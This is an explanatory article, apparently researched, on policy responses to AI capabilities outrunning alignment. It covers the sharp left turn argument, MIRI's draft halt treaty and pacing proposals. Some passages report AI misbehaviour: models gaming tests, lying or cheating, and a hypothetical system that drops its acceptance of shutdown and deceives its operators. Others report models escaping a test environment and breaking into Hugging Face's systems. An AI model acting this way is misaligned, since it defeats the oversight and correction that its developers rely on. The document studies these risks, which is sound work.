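# Strategic responses if no technical agenda addresses capabilities outrunning alignment

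## The problem of capabilities outrunning alignment

Capabilities outrunning alignment is a predicted failure in artificial intelligence (AI) development, in which a system's abilities grow and carry over to new situations but its disposition to do what people want does not. Some researchers expect this failure to end in human extinction, and some of them also think no current line of technical research would prevent it. Anyone who thinks both views have a fair chance of being right has to look beyond alignment research. The options include stopping the most advanced AI work, slowing it down, making humans more intelligent, building more limited AI, and promising to stop once there are signs of danger.

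### Capabilities and alignment

Suppose a company gives an AI model a program with a bug and a set of automatic tests, and asks it to fix the bug. The model's capabilities are what it can do, regardless of what it is inclined to do, and here they include writing working code. The model is aligned if it pursues what its developers or users intend, even when no one can check. A capable, aligned model fixes the bug, but a capable, misaligned one may write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers without fixing the bug.

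Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, lists gaming tests among the faults of Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model the company released in early 2025. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) adds that engineers can still catch this because they can read and understand what their models produce. He expects many current methods to stop working as they do now once models act in ways their makers cannot follow.

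The worry concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. According to *AI #197* (2026), an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly AI newsletter, the newest in early December 2026 was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. No one has built superintelligence, a more advanced AI that would outperform the best human experts at nearly every mental task.

### The sharp left turn

The best-known argument that capabilities will outrun alignment comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that turned to the alignment problem around 2003. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares named this event the "sharp left turn". His argument has five steps.

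1. Some developer trains a system that applies what it has learned far outside the situations in its training. It masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world, and it needs no practice at its most dangerous feats. Humans reached the Moon without generations of natural selection for rocket engineers.
2. Abilities carry over like this because a simple logical structure underlies them. Very different training tasks teach the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking, much as any pile of apples teaches the same arithmetic. Soares compares general competence to a well: a system pushed far enough slides in.
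3. Goals have no comparable structure to pull them into place. Good reasoning serves one aim as well as another, so what the system aims at stays a "free parameter".
4. Growing competence also undoes good behaviour that training had produced. A system with almost any goal does better at it by staying switched on. A trained habit of accepting shutdown gets in the way, and a system that reasons well enough will drop the habit.
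5. Alignment therefore fails at about the moment when the system becomes dangerous. This is an alignment breakdown, the point at which a system that behaved as intended stops doing so because its capabilities have grown.

Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that passed on more of their genes, and the hunger and sexual desire it produced served that end well enough. Humans can now understand genetic fitness but have not adopted it as their purpose. They invented contraception and still enjoy food for its own sake.

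Soares invents a company, OpenMind, to show how the failure would look from inside. OpenMind's engineers train their systems in video games and simulations to follow goals stated in English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, and to leave the Minecraft landscape intact. The systems also learn to answer moral questions correctly, and the engineers conclude that alignment was easy. Then one system makes the sharp left turn. Its training against reasoning errors holds up in the new conditions, but its training to accept shutdown does not, and it begins to deceive its operators where deception helps. None of this requires recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Soares points out that humans outstripped every other animal without being able to redesign their own minds.

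The argument is much stronger on why goals might fail to carry over than on why the change should be sudden. Soares supports suddenness with a single historical case, human evolution, and says he is summarising his position, not fully defending it. He lists the usual objections himself: natural selection was not an intelligent designer, humans may not stand so far above the evolutionary trend, and the decisive step may have been culture, which AI systems cannot invent a second time. Pope (2023), in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, develops this line of objection and argues that the human leap had causes peculiar to evolution. If he is right, the leap is weak evidence about machine training. Soares grants that human designers, unlike natural selection, can foresee trouble and adjust their methods, but he does not think current proposals make enough use of this advantage.

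Byrnes (2025) reviews the dispute in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* and finds a narrower point of disagreement. Optimists argue that alignment may generalise further than capabilities do, because an AI with a robust motive to be obedient can apply it in a very wide range of situations. Pessimists question whether the AI has that motive or only something that resembles it in training. Byrnes attributes part of the dispute to different assumptions about how much autonomy future systems will have and how closely people will supervise them. He is mostly pessimistic himself.

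### Whether anyone is working on it

Soares followed his argument with *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), which gives his own reading of about a dozen approaches to alignment. He asked of each what would keep the desired property in place after the sharp left turn. He wrote most of the survey as dialogues with imagined versions of the researchers, warned that he had probably misread some of them, and showed only a few of the drafts to the people concerned.

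One of Soares's examples is a plan to train AI systems to be truthful and then ask them whether they are plotting anything. He replies that nobody knows how to make a highly capable system keep pursuing any chosen aim, even one as simple as making as much diamond as possible. Diamond can be specified as carbon atoms in a particular lattice. Truth is much harder to specify because it depends on the listener's state of mind and on which omissions count as misleading. The plan therefore assumes a solution to a harder problem than the diamond one, which is itself unsolved.

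Another example is eliciting latent knowledge, in which developers train a second system to report what the first one knows, so that they can catch deception early and train it away. Soares sees two obstacles. The first system may gain much of its new ability outside training, just as humans get most of their technical knowledge from culture and textbooks rather than genes, so there may be no training step at which to correct it. Its concepts may also change so fast that the second system can no longer interpret them. If the second system keeps up, it has gone through a sharp left turn itself, and developers need a way to keep it honest as well.

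Soares counted roughly three research directions, all with MIRI's support, that attack part of the problem. He thought one or two more could help if they succeeded far beyond his expectations. These are John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions (the idea that any capable mind will arrive at similar concepts) and an ambitious form of interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). Two others might add a little safety, and at least nine either assume the problem away or try to avoid it. He judged that the large majority of the field, measured by hours worked, was not working on the problem.

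Three of the nine are not alignment techniques: Eric Drexler's proposal to build many narrow AI services in place of one general system, political coordination among developers and governments, and the enhancement of human intelligence. Soares classed them as ways to get around the problem. In 2022 he thought global coordination could not be done, though he invited others to prove him wrong. Less than two years later, his own organisation, MIRI, had made it the chief objective. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI called for an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans, and described most alignment research as "orthogonal to the core difficulties". MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) attributed the change to staff losing hope of a technical solution in time and gaining some hope in governments.

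Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose work on truthful AI Soares had criticised, replied that the project never aimed at the hard part. He said that he could not yet see that part clearly and that a head-on attempt might miss the point entirely, so he preferred to build up useful knowledge around it. Some newer experiments test Soares's question. OpenAI's researchers trained a model on documents about well-behaved AI, between its initial training on text and its later instruction training, to see whether good behaviour would generalise. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports that the effect appeared on tests close to the training material but faded on more realistic ones, where documents about badly behaved AI produced much the same scores. The result is early and covers only one method, and the researchers still hope that other versions will do better.

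### A neglected problem of ordinary difficulty

Soares regards alignment as a normal problem of mastering a scientific field, and he rejects as "flatly false" the common reading that he thinks it is extraordinarily hard. In his view it is perhaps somewhat harder than physics because intelligence is complicated, or perhaps somewhat easier because researchers can look inside a working mind more readily than inside an atom. The problem is worse because people probably have to master the field before they have spent much time with generally intelligent machines. In 2022 he feared "death by problem not assailed".

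If the trouble is neglect, the obvious remedy is to recruit more researchers and direct them to the right question, which does not require any government to halt AI development. Soares asked for this, but he also estimated that the three to six people then doing the kind of work he favoured would need a century at the pace of the previous decade, and he doubted that the world had that long. By 2024 he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had gone further and held that humanity should enhance human minds before attempting alignment. A reader who replied to MIRI's strategy update argued instead that if only ten or twenty people have ever tried original approaches, and many of them shared the same assumptions, their failure is weak evidence about what a larger and more varied group could do.

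### Three separate claims

The hard-alignment hypothesis is that capabilities will outrun alignment and that no current technical agenda addresses this. People who hold it usually add that nobody will see the breakdown coming. Any of these three claims can be false while the others are true, and the strategic responses do not all depend on the same ones.

If alignment will not break down as capabilities grow, no response is needed to prevent that, though some responses might still reduce other dangers, such as misuse. Two of the responses assume a breakdown only in some systems. People who favor AI systems that are not agents, meaning systems that do not pursue goals over many steps by taking actions in the world, expect alignment to break down in agents and hope it will hold in other systems. People who would cap how general or capable AI may become expect a breakdown only above some level.

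If a breakdown is coming but some existing agenda could prevent it, researchers would need time to finish the work and developers would need a reason to use it. Pacing (deliberately slowing frontier progress without stopping it) might be enough, as might a pause (a stop meant to end at a date or when a condition is met). A halt, which has no fixed end date, would be harder to justify. So would a programme to raise human intelligence, which makes most sense if present-day researchers cannot solve the problem. If no agenda addresses the problem, extra time helps only to the extent that people use it to produce new ideas.

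How late it is safe to act depends on whether anyone can see a breakdown coming. If warning signs will appear, developers can carry on while watching for them, and can make conditional commitments to stop or add safeguards if a stated threshold is reached. MIRI's second-best policy, an "off switch" that gives governments the legal and technical means to shut down AI projects if they later decide they must, also depends on warning signs. Soares expects little help from such signs because he thinks most of the advance evidence is already available. He admits this makes his view awkward to test, and says a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. A cap on capabilities also requires foresight, and predictions of new abilities have been poor. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, tracks how accurately the company's models predict the next piece of a text. In OpenAI's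 *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he reports that major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged past a level of accuracy that nobody had known in advance to be significant. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* (2026) reports that he also expects the methods for auditing alignment to get worse.

Many researchers reject the claim that a breakdown is coming, or the claim that nothing addresses it. Some told the news outlet Transformer, in *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), that models absorb human values from human text and that progress has been smooth enough for developers to fail, learn and try again. Leike reports that simple corrections sharply reduced measured misbehaviour during 2025, and he expects AI systems to take over much of the remaining research. His colleague Hubinger agrees in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025)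 that current models are fairly well aligned, but he remains very worried about later ones.

### The responses and their advocates

Several of the responses now have advocates inside the companies that build frontier models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has published two essays under the title *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based on predictive accuracy and other measurements, until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call this a good idea but weaker than other ways of pacing. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds, including one for AI dramatically accelerating progress. Mowshowitz, in *AI #193* (2026), quotes a warning in the company's filing for a stock-market listing that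 it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

| Response | What it tries to change | Best-known advocates |
|---|---|---|
| Halting frontier development | Whether the most advanced work continues at all | MIRI, including Yudkowsky and Soares |
| Slowing it without stopping | The speed of the work | Amodei; Larsen and colleagues |
| Raising human intelligence first | The ability of the people who would have to solve alignment | Soares and Yudkowsky |
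| Building systems that are not agents | The kind of AI that developers build | Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning; Drexler |
| Setting a ceiling | How general or capable AI may become | Pachocki, for limits that developers could later raise |
| Relying on warning signs | The moment at which people act | Researchers who expect gradual progress, such as Leike |
| Promising in advance to stop | What developers must do when a threshold is reached | Anthropic, in its Responsible Scaling Policy |

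## Halting frontier development by international agreement

A halt could work without anyone solving alignment, but governments would have to agree on it, watch each other and act against anyone who refused. MIRI has argued for a halt since 2023, and in November 2025 four members of its technical governance team published a draft treaty.

### The argument

MIRI's 2024 strategy update and the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, make much the same argument.

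1. Developers will probably build AI smarter than humans, and may do so soon. In a 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median forecast for general AI at about the human level was nine years.
2. If developers build superintelligence with methods and knowledge close to today's, it will cause human extinction.
3. Alignment researchers are very unlikely to change this in time.
4. The danger is the same whoever builds the system, so a country or company that stops protects nobody if others carry on.
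5. Governments can still act, because politicians and the public have begun to take the danger seriously.

MIRI calls for an international halt to frontier AI development until people understand these systems far better and can keep them away from malicious or careless users.

The book supports its claim about extinction by pointing to how developers make AI. They adjust billions of numbers until a model behaves well, rather than writing in its goals, and nobody can work out from those numbers what it would pursue in a new situation. The draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), adds evidence from existing models. Users can still trick them into giving forbidden answers, and some models lie or cheat on tests despite their developers' efforts. The treaty paper argues that if developers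 cannot fix these faults, they are unlikely to fix harder ones that appear only when a system is too powerful for a second attempt. The faults show that training is unreliable, but they fall well short of showing that extinction is the likely result. The book's near-certainty depends mainly on theoretical arguments like the sharp left turn.

The draft argues that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, because governments already impose strict rules, for example on nuclear plants, to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. It cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of the AI researchers who responded gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. More people can accept this argument than one that requires near-certainty, but it is harder to defend. Its defenders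 can't assume that almost any sacrifice is justified, as someone sure of extinction would, so they also have to ask how much a halt would lower the risk and how much would be lost by halting.

Neither version explains by itself why governments should stop development now instead of slowing it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Slowing to 50 km/h does not make the driver safe, because he cannot see the edge. The comparison fits the view that nobody can predict when AI will become dangerous, but it leaves out competition between developers, which is the reason for wanting a treaty.

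The strategy update describes a 2023 US Senate forum as a sign that governments might act. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened the forum by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was. In a note to the update, Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, disagreed with MIRI's turn toward policy. She expected more from technical work on safety standards, and from persuading decision-makers at AI companies, than from regulation in the next one to three years. Almost three years after the update, no government has adopted a halt.

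### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues wrote the treaty as an example, with commentary on most of its articles, and describe its numbers as best guesses. The United States and China would lead it, since most frontier development happens there. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

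Both countries would have a seat and a veto on an Executive Council. A technical body under the council would run the monitoring, and in an emergency its director could change a limit for 30 days, effective immediately. All parties would promise not to build superintelligence, which the treaty defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that ability, so the working rules limit things that inspectors can count.

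#### Limits on training

| What the rule covers | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Small training run | Up to 10²² FLOP | No duty to report |
| Medium training run | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by inspectors, approved methods only |
| Large training run | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
| Cluster of AI chips | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared facilities, under monitoring |

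An H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and an H100-equivalent is the same computing speed from any chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. The limits on chips and on training support each other, because sixteen H100s need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared cluster of legal size could do small training runs, but a banned run would be impractical.

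The ban's threshold for training compute would be below what frontier models used in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the threshold. Companies could keep running these models, but a limit on further training would prevent large changes to them. Limiting what a system can do was the preferred option, but nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it.

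A developer planning a medium-sized training run would have to report its code, data and expected compute. Both American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could ask for copies of the unfinished model and could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

#### Finding and watching chips

These rules work only if governments know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster above the limit, bring it into a declared facility and submit a register of its chips. Large data centres could stay in place and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. Each country would update its register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

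Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory, which is feasible because so few companies make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Taiwan's political status complicates inspections there, since most governments do not recognise it as a state. However, Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections without having joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the proposal suggests a similar arrangement for chips.

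Inspectors would then have to check what the chips are doing. Running an existing model (inference) would stay legal. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables could rule out large training runs. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared computations to check the results. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Chips that securely report their own use might one day replace many of the inspectors, but by one estimate they will take another two to five years to develop.

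#### Limits on research

Limits on compute would weaken quickly without limits on research, because better methods get more out of the same compute. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match a current run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP after one year, about the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, and one of about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP after five. A single invention can also equal years of ordinary progress. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, which is nearly two years of progress at the estimated rate.

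The treaty would therefore ban research that makes general AI more capable, along with research that would make cheating harder to detect. Developers could still build AI for particular uses, such as self-driving cars. In medium-sized training runs they could use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had done banned research. According to the paper, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. The paper describes restrictions on research as controversial and normally a bad idea, but presents them as the only way to make the halt last.

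#### Rivals, outsiders and an end to the halt

An agreement would not require the United States and China to trust each other, because each would continue its own intelligence gathering and send its own inspectors. The START I treaty of 1991 led to hundreds of on-site inspections of American and Soviet nuclear forces in its first few years, and the International Atomic Energy Agency runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras around the world. These precedents show that governments can accept such arrangements, but they do not prove that the arrangements would work for AI.

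Countries that refused to join would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them, while members could buy chips under monitoring. If a country outside the treaty tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then move to other ways of disrupting the project, which the proposal leaves mostly unspecified. Yudkowsky was more explicit in *TIME* in 2023, writing that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

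The halt could last for decades. According to the proposal, a five-year stop might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. It suggests lifting the restrictions when alignment researchers have been solving problems successfully for several years and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. At that point, it also recommends strong controls against misuse and a single AI project under global monitoring. MIRI's strategy update admits that regulators may find it hard to tell when it is safe to continue.

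#### What could make it fail

The draft lists several costs: the United States would give up its lead in AI, inspections might leak secrets, companies and investors would lose money, and everyone would miss out on some of the benefits of better AI. According to the draft, there is no political will yet for such a treaty, so it outlines a version that begins with transparency and confidence-building measures and adds restrictions later.

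They believe the treaty would have been technically sufficient in 2025 but progress in AI could make it inadequate. Its main purpose is to stop developers from training dangerous systems. If one already existed, governments would also have to control who runs it, which would require much more intrusive monitoring. The same problem would arise with AI that can do much of AI research, since it could find the better methods that the treaty is meant to prevent.

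That point may be close, judging by Anthropic's warning to investors about accelerating progress. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither event shows that a system capable of catastrophe exists. But the draft leaves older models in use, and at the end of 2026 those would include models far more capable than its drafters had in mind.

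### Other calls for a halt

In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. It asked all AI labs to pause the training of more powerful systems for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not. More than 30,000 people signed, including Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading lab paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In the same *TIME* article, he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs.

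In October 2025, tens of thousands of people signed another statement, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and strong support from the public. Unlike the 2023 letter, which called for a pause of a minimum length, it set conditions for lifting the prohibition. It did not explain how to enforce the prohibition, and Scher and colleagues offer their treaty as one way to enforce it.

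In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and courts could dissolve companies. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. Casar says it would also immediately halt AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans (*Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Orlando Advocate).

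The bill's definition of superintelligence could extend its permanent ban to some existing frontier models. According to a summary that MeriTalk cites, the definition covers systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. A court might decide that some frontier models already meet that standard. The draft treaty's definition, by contrast, requires the ability to destroy humanity.

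The bill would also bind only the United States, and MIRI estimates that this might gain about six months. Its sponsors want to use diplomacy and export controls to stop other countries from building superintelligence, but a national law cannot guarantee that. Congress is unlikely to pass the bill. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders plans to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January.

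### Objections and replies

#### Secret projects

A country could sign the treaty and continue frontier development in secret. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to easily find data centres with 100,000 H100s, and probably to find those with about 10,000. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and think clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

At the assumed speed, 1,000 H100s would reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days, so a country might break the treaty without anyone noticing. The same cluster would take more than three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit. This safety margin makes small violations less dangerous, as long as methods do not improve much. The margin is smaller for larger clusters, since 10,000 hidden chips would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months.

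Another weakness is that the council approves surprise inspections by consensus, which seems to give each of the two powers a say over inspections of its own sites. The proposal relies partly on whistleblowers and on each side's spying to fill the gap.

A country could also leave the treaty openly and use the chips it already has. Destroying all AI chips and the factories that make them would prevent this, since rebuilding might take a decade or more. The proposal keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, even though this leaves less warning time.

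#### Progress with little compute

If researchers keep finding better methods, the limits on chips will eventually fail. The technical body could test models from medium-sized training runs and lower the limits as those models improve. But after enough years of progress, it would have to monitor ordinary consumer computers, which the proposal describes as morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

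The treaty's durability depends on the research ban, which is harder to verify than the chip rules because researchers can work without a large data centre. The treaty is meant to manage this by tracking a small number of skilled people. AI systems that do research would undermine that plan, because a secret project would need fewer experts.

#### Government power

Enforcing the treaty would give governments a great deal of power. They would track researchers, monitor computing and possibly take over private property. In the United States, one proposal is for the government to use eminent domain, its power to take property for public use if it pays compensation. Critics could reasonably fear that governments would abuse these powers.

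Some supporters of a treaty reply that the alternative is worse, because without one a private company would probably build superintelligence, and between one and ten people might end up controlling the most powerful technology in the world. They add that narrow legal powers, public reporting and joint international control would limit abuse.

The comparison has a weakness, because a few people could control superintelligence only if somebody managed to align it, which MIRI thinks is unlikely. The reply works best against critics who are more optimistic about alignment. Critics who share MIRI's pessimism have to weigh the danger of abuse directly against the danger of extinction.

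#### "Infeasible and undesirable"

Amodei supports slowing AI development, but in his second essay on pacing he calls stopping or pausing it "infeasible and undesirable". His reasons, as quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

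Amodei's worry about authoritarian states is a strong objection to a halt by democracies alone, but it has less force against a treaty that binds China and lets others verify its compliance. The benefits of AI would count for little if building it were likely to kill everyone. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether developers can build it safely. Amodei thinks they can, while MIRI thinks they cannot with anything like current methods.

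Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts and the AI 2040 plan for an internationally coordinated slowdown. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so the two countries would probably have to cooperate. He thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, then push hard for a deal such as AI 2040 or MIRI's treaty. If China were determined to race anyway, he thinks the United States should resume development as slowly as it can without losing.

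A pause of this kind would use up some of the American lead before China had agreed to anything. If MIRI's six-month estimate of that lead is right, the pause would have to produce a deal quickly.

### Where talks between the United States and China stand

The United States and China have started to talk about AI safety, but as of early December 2026 neither had proposed a halt. In September they agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, in which the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Donald Trump's administration uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the American name does not mean the talks are about superintelligence in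 MIRI's sense.

Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that, before a summit in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue aims to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice for testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and let each side alert the other to serious incidents.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and Trump said they had talked about superintelligence without going into exactly what it means. Bessent later said they had also agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the summit includes this agreement.

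In public, Xi has been more open to cooperation than Trump. According to the Chinese state news agency, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). During the same trip, Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Xi's statement is vague and does not commit China to inspections, so it is weak evidence of whether China would accept MIRI's treaty.

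Other governments have gone a little further in public. According to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared in September that AI must stay under human control. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to halt development of the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement.

An incident channel and shared testing practices would fit the first stage of MIRI's gradual plan, which starts with transparency. Nothing the two governments have announced limits training, registers chips or allows inspections. The treaty would let China buy chips under monitoring, but American policy is moving in the opposite direction. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on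 China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said American labs must keep their lead. He also said China is trying to build its own chip industry, though he thinks it is probably many years behind. If China succeeds, inspectors will have to monitor a second supply chain, which will make the treaty harder to enforce.

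## Slowing frontier development without stopping it

Under MIRI's treaty, companies could keep using AI but could not make it much more capable. Pacing would let them keep improving it, but more slowly. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as control over when developers build AI above a given level of capability, in one country or worldwide. A halt would delay such AI until a condition for lifting the halt was met, while pacing would delay it by weeks, months or years.

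Most pacing proposals target recursive self-improvement. Companies already use their models to write code and run experiments. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Weakening this feedback loop would slow progress without banning any model.

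Some people prefer slowing to stopping because nobody knows when extra time will matter most. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that a pause at the wrong moment wastes time and prevents people from learning when the right moment is. It recommends measures that governments can tighten or loosen as they learn more, such as a cap that rises each year or a tax with a variable rate. This flexibility helps only if governments can recognise the danger in time, and Soares expects little advance warning.

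### Calls to pace

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a short public statement. The signatories include Amodei, Pachocki, Leike, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. They warn that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberate pacing. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet, and the statement does not commit them to anything. Sutskever added that such an effort will work only if it is international, and that a bad implementation could make things worse.

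Amodei (2026) went further in September, calling for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He wanted companies to have enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to have enough time to confirm that they had done so, but he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

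Amodei's plan has three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would have to help, because some agreements between competitors raise legal problems.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of verifying what the other side does.

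Anthropic committed to outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls for laws requiring risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic will wait 14 days as an experiment, and it has delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks.

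### Caps on compute for AI research

AI companies divide their compute between serving customers and doing research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose capping the share that goes to capabilities research, which makes models more capable. In their example, this share falls from 66% to 20%, and the company uses 51% of its compute to serve customers. The company could still earn money and do safety research.

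The cap should work if better AI depends on compute for experiments as well as for the final training run. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models this using the time horizon, the length of task an AI system can complete, measured by how long a person would need. In the model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. But the model assumes that researchers need compute to find better methods, which rules out runaway acceleration through better software alone. If AI systems learned to get much more out of each experiment, a cap would slow progress less than the model predicts.

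To enforce the cap, Dean and Larsen would have each company log every job on its chips, including the computing hours, who ran it and the model involved. The company would sort the jobs into categories and disclose the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. A company could cheat by leaving jobs out of the log or by labelling capabilities research as something else. Some work is also hard to classify, since making a model more reliable can make it both safer and more useful.

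Dean and Larsen say that the basic version of their audit could not verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies a strong reason to cheat. With further measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of a company's compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%.

Lifland and colleagues suggest requiring companies to use at least 70% of their compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for everything else. Companies would also have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. Auditors would not have to decide whether each project was really about safety, because a company that used this share to make its models more capable would be giving the results to its competitors.

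A cap expressed as a percentage becomes looser as companies buy more chips. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, also considers a fixed limit, which would hold each company's compute for AI research to 10% of its total at the end of 2026, or to zero. Westover presents these limits as a stopgap while governments work toward an international ban. He opposes relying on safety cases (structured arguments that a given system will not cause unacceptable harm) to set the pace.

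### Waiting periods before a new model helps build the next

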